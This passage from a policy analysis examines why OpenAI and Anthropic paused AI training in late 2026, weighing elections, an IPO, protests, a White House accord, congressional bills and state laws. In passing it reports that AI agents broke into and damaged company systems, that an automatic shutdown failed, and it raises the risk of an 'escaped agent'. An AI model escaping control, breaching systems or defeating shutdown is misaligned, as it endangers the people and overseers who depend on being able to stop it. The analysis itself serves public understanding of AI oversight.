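OpenAI's pauses in the summer and in September came before the November elections, so the results cannot have caused them. At most, OpenAI was anticipating closer scrutiny. Anthropic's announcement came after the vote. Actualno noted that the company was preparing for a Democratic Congress, and The Business Times wrote that the Democrats' victories had made safety legislation more likely. But pretraining had been due in November, and Anthropic may have decided to postpone it before the results were known. Amodei said only that the decision was recent.

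A company that expects regulation can act first either to show that no law is necessary or to try to shape the law that is coming. Amodei is plainly doing the latter, since he asks Congress to make rules like his own compulsory. A firm date for the decision would help explain it, because a delay agreed in September would be evidence against the elections as a cause.

The stock market listing is even more ambiguous. Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest initial offering on record, raising $81 billion, and announced the delay 11 days later. A company about to sell shares might avoid anything that reduces its future revenue, but it might equally want to avoid a disastrous incident just after listing. Before the listing, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Actualno. Because the listing could have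 pushed the company either way, its timing is hardly evidence of why Anthropic announced the delay.

WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but we can't infer the company's reasons for delaying from that either.

### Protest

Protest is the weakest explanation for what the companies did. OpenAI first paused after discovering the attack, months before PauseAI's surge of volunteers in September. The large San Francisco march took place on 11 July, but there is no sign that it influenced the decision to pause. When students occupied OpenAI's Washington office on 10 August, the first pause had probably been under way for some time. None of the companies mentioned protesters among its reasons, though an executive who had given in to them would be reluctant to say so.

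The companies' actions also bore little resemblance to what the marchers asked for. Stop the AI Race wanted each chief executive to promise a pause if everyone else paused, but instead single companies stopped briefly for their own reasons. Protesters have gone to Google DeepMind's London office since 2023, and one of the 2025 hunger strikes took place there, yet Google has publicly slowed the least. Google is only one company, but if protest had a strong direct effect, it should be easiest to see there.

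An indirect effect is harder to rule out. Protests may have helped keep AI in the news, made uneasy employees feel less alone and made politicians more willing to listen. Testing this would require internal records or testimony from people involved in the decisions. For now, a protest group that claims the pauses as a victory can cite only their timing as evidence.

### Trump and the White House accord

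President Trump refused binding limits throughout the autumn. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Edelson, and claimed that his administration had already stopped Amodei and others from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Later that month he told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes".

At the end of September, Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety auditors. The accord left room for later regulation, but he spoke of "self-policing".

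The accord seems to place few limits on the speed of AI development, since Zuckerberg and Huang both signed it two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. An auditor can tell a company that it is ignoring its own safety rules, which is useful, but because the agreement is voluntary, the company decides how to respond.

The accord cannot have caused the commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI had already made. Amodei writes that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his own plan for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had adopted on 12 September. If the accord has an effect, it will be at companies that had promised less. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told CityNews that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." It will be difficult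 for oversight to keep up under an accord that lets each company choose its auditor and decide how to respond.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The strictest proposal in Congress is still the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban the development and use of superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

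The pause would end when federal safety regulations took effect, whereas PauseAI wants it to last until people know how to build safe AI. Much would therefore depend on how demanding the regulations were. Weak rules would end the pause early and leave only the ban, which covers systems nobody has built yet. The agency could matter more than the pause or the ban, because it would keep working after the public lost interest.

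The bill had not passed by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it after the new members take their seats in January 2027. If it then passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. After the elections, Sanders called on the new majority to pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence and stop the building of data centres. In the first week of December he said that AI development should count as a national emergency. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, wanted Congress to act before 2027.

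### The midterm elections and the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November. The Business Times called their victories sweeping and gave both the victories and growing public concern about AI as separate reasons to expect legislation. It did not claim that the concern had caused the victories.

There is little evidence here that AI decided many votes. Edelson called it a burning issue seven weeks before polling day but gave no figures on how people intended to vote. The AP-NORC poll later that month gives reason for doubt, since neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI. Better evidence would come from exit polls that asked people which issue mattered most, or from a comparison of similar districts where only some candidates campaigned on AI. Without that evidence, the elections are best seen as having changed who controls the agenda, for reasons that may have had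 little to do with AI.

The party has no single plan. CityNews lists the leading ideas as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules for high-risk models. Some legislators also want companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop a system during a breach. Most of these proposals resemble Amodei's principles or Public Citizen's list, and none includes a pause. Legislators disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether to create a Senate committee on AI.

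A kill switch and compulsory reports address the incidents fairly directly. In September, OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when it was needed, and the company's late warning to Australia is the obvious argument for compulsory reports. Rules on both would be useful even to someone who thinks development should go at full speed.

Inquiries into the companies have so far embarrassed them more than they have led to new laws. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early December Huang answered questions at two hearings, but these were about whether China could have obtained powerful chips through Nvidia. At the second, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that technology companies cannot police themselves.

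The measures closest to becoming law in December also concerned China. Legislators were negotiating over three bills to include in a defence act that had to pass by the end of the year. The bills would tighten tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Amodei and OpenAI supported them. The bills were meant to slow China, but chip tracking is also the first thing inspectors would need under MIRI's treaty.

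Campaigners are trying to push the new Congress further. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear weapons, with a budget of at least a million dollars. It wants a halt to all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that Congress is slow and that a halt would give it time to write good laws. He also expects the remaining support for unrestricted development to collapse suddenly. This is more a hope than a forecast, but CityNews reports that some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down.

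### The states and China

Some of the regulation that now looks like a response to the break-ins predates them. California's 2025 law SB 53 already required frontier developers to publish how they manage serious risks. By April 2026 New York had finalised its RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers but doesn't take effect until January 2027. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework covering children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. CityNews does not list keeping AI under human control among the framework's aims.

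| Measure | When it began | What it would do to the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Before July 2026 | Little directly; they mainly add duties to plan and report |
| White House legislative framework | March 2026 | Nothing; it stresses other harms |
| Sanders–Casar bill | September 2026 | Pause advanced development, if it became law |
| US–China agreement on AI dangers | September 2026 | Nothing directly; the two governments would share information |
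| White House accord | September 2026 | Nothing directly; it relies on auditors and voluntary measures |

State laws may still influence federal policy. Purser was more hopeful about a federal law than she had been a year earlier, partly because several states had begun to pass laws "aggressively". Companies that face many different state laws often come to prefer one national law. But companies can meet legal requirements with paperwork that changes little. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate one that it treats as the real policy.

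The agreement with China came after the incidents. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, he agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe, the Los Angeles Times reported. Amodei praised the plan for a hotline on incidents. A hotline would be useful because it could stop one country from mistaking an escaped agent for an attack by the other. But it doesn't limit either country's training, and Trump ruled out slowing American development soon afterwards. The recent break-ins probably gave the subject some urgency, but the only public evidence for that is again the order of events.

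### What the earlier halts suggest about these

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic met the first condition from the earlier cases, that an authority controlled something the work could not do without, but here the authority was the company itself. Each company could stop a training run in hours, without a new law, and restart it just as easily. The federal government still has no licence to withhold. Amodei's proposed law or the Sanders–Casar bill would change that, but the accord does not.

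There are many more proposals than there were in July. A legislator in January 2027 will be able to choose among Amodei's five principles, the Democrats' lists and a bill that includes a full pause. But the second condition also requires a proposal that the people in power will accept, and Trump has two more years in office. He signed the accord, which suggests that he might accept audits but gives no reason to expect him to accept a limit on training.

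The company pauses did well on the third condition, because everybody inside OpenAI can recognise "reinforcement learning on our latest models", but outsiders can't see whether it is happening. Training restarted on 1 October, and the public did not learn of this until 23 October. A rival deciding whether to slow down too would have had no reliable way to check whether training was still paused. Embedded evaluators could solve this if they had enough access and could report quickly.

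Cost probably explains why the stops were so short. A company can afford to stop for 11 days or two weeks, especially when agents are damaging its own systems, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news of a six-week delay. A pause of three years and two months, like the one on gain-of-function research, would be much harder to afford for a company that had just taken $81 billion from investors.

On the fifth condition, OpenAI's offline training environment is the most solid result of the pauses, and Anthropic's waiting period could become another. Neither company has to keep these measures. OpenAI resumed work under new precautions but without proof that it was safe, as happened in all three earlier cases, and the company says it expects to have to "hit pause" again.
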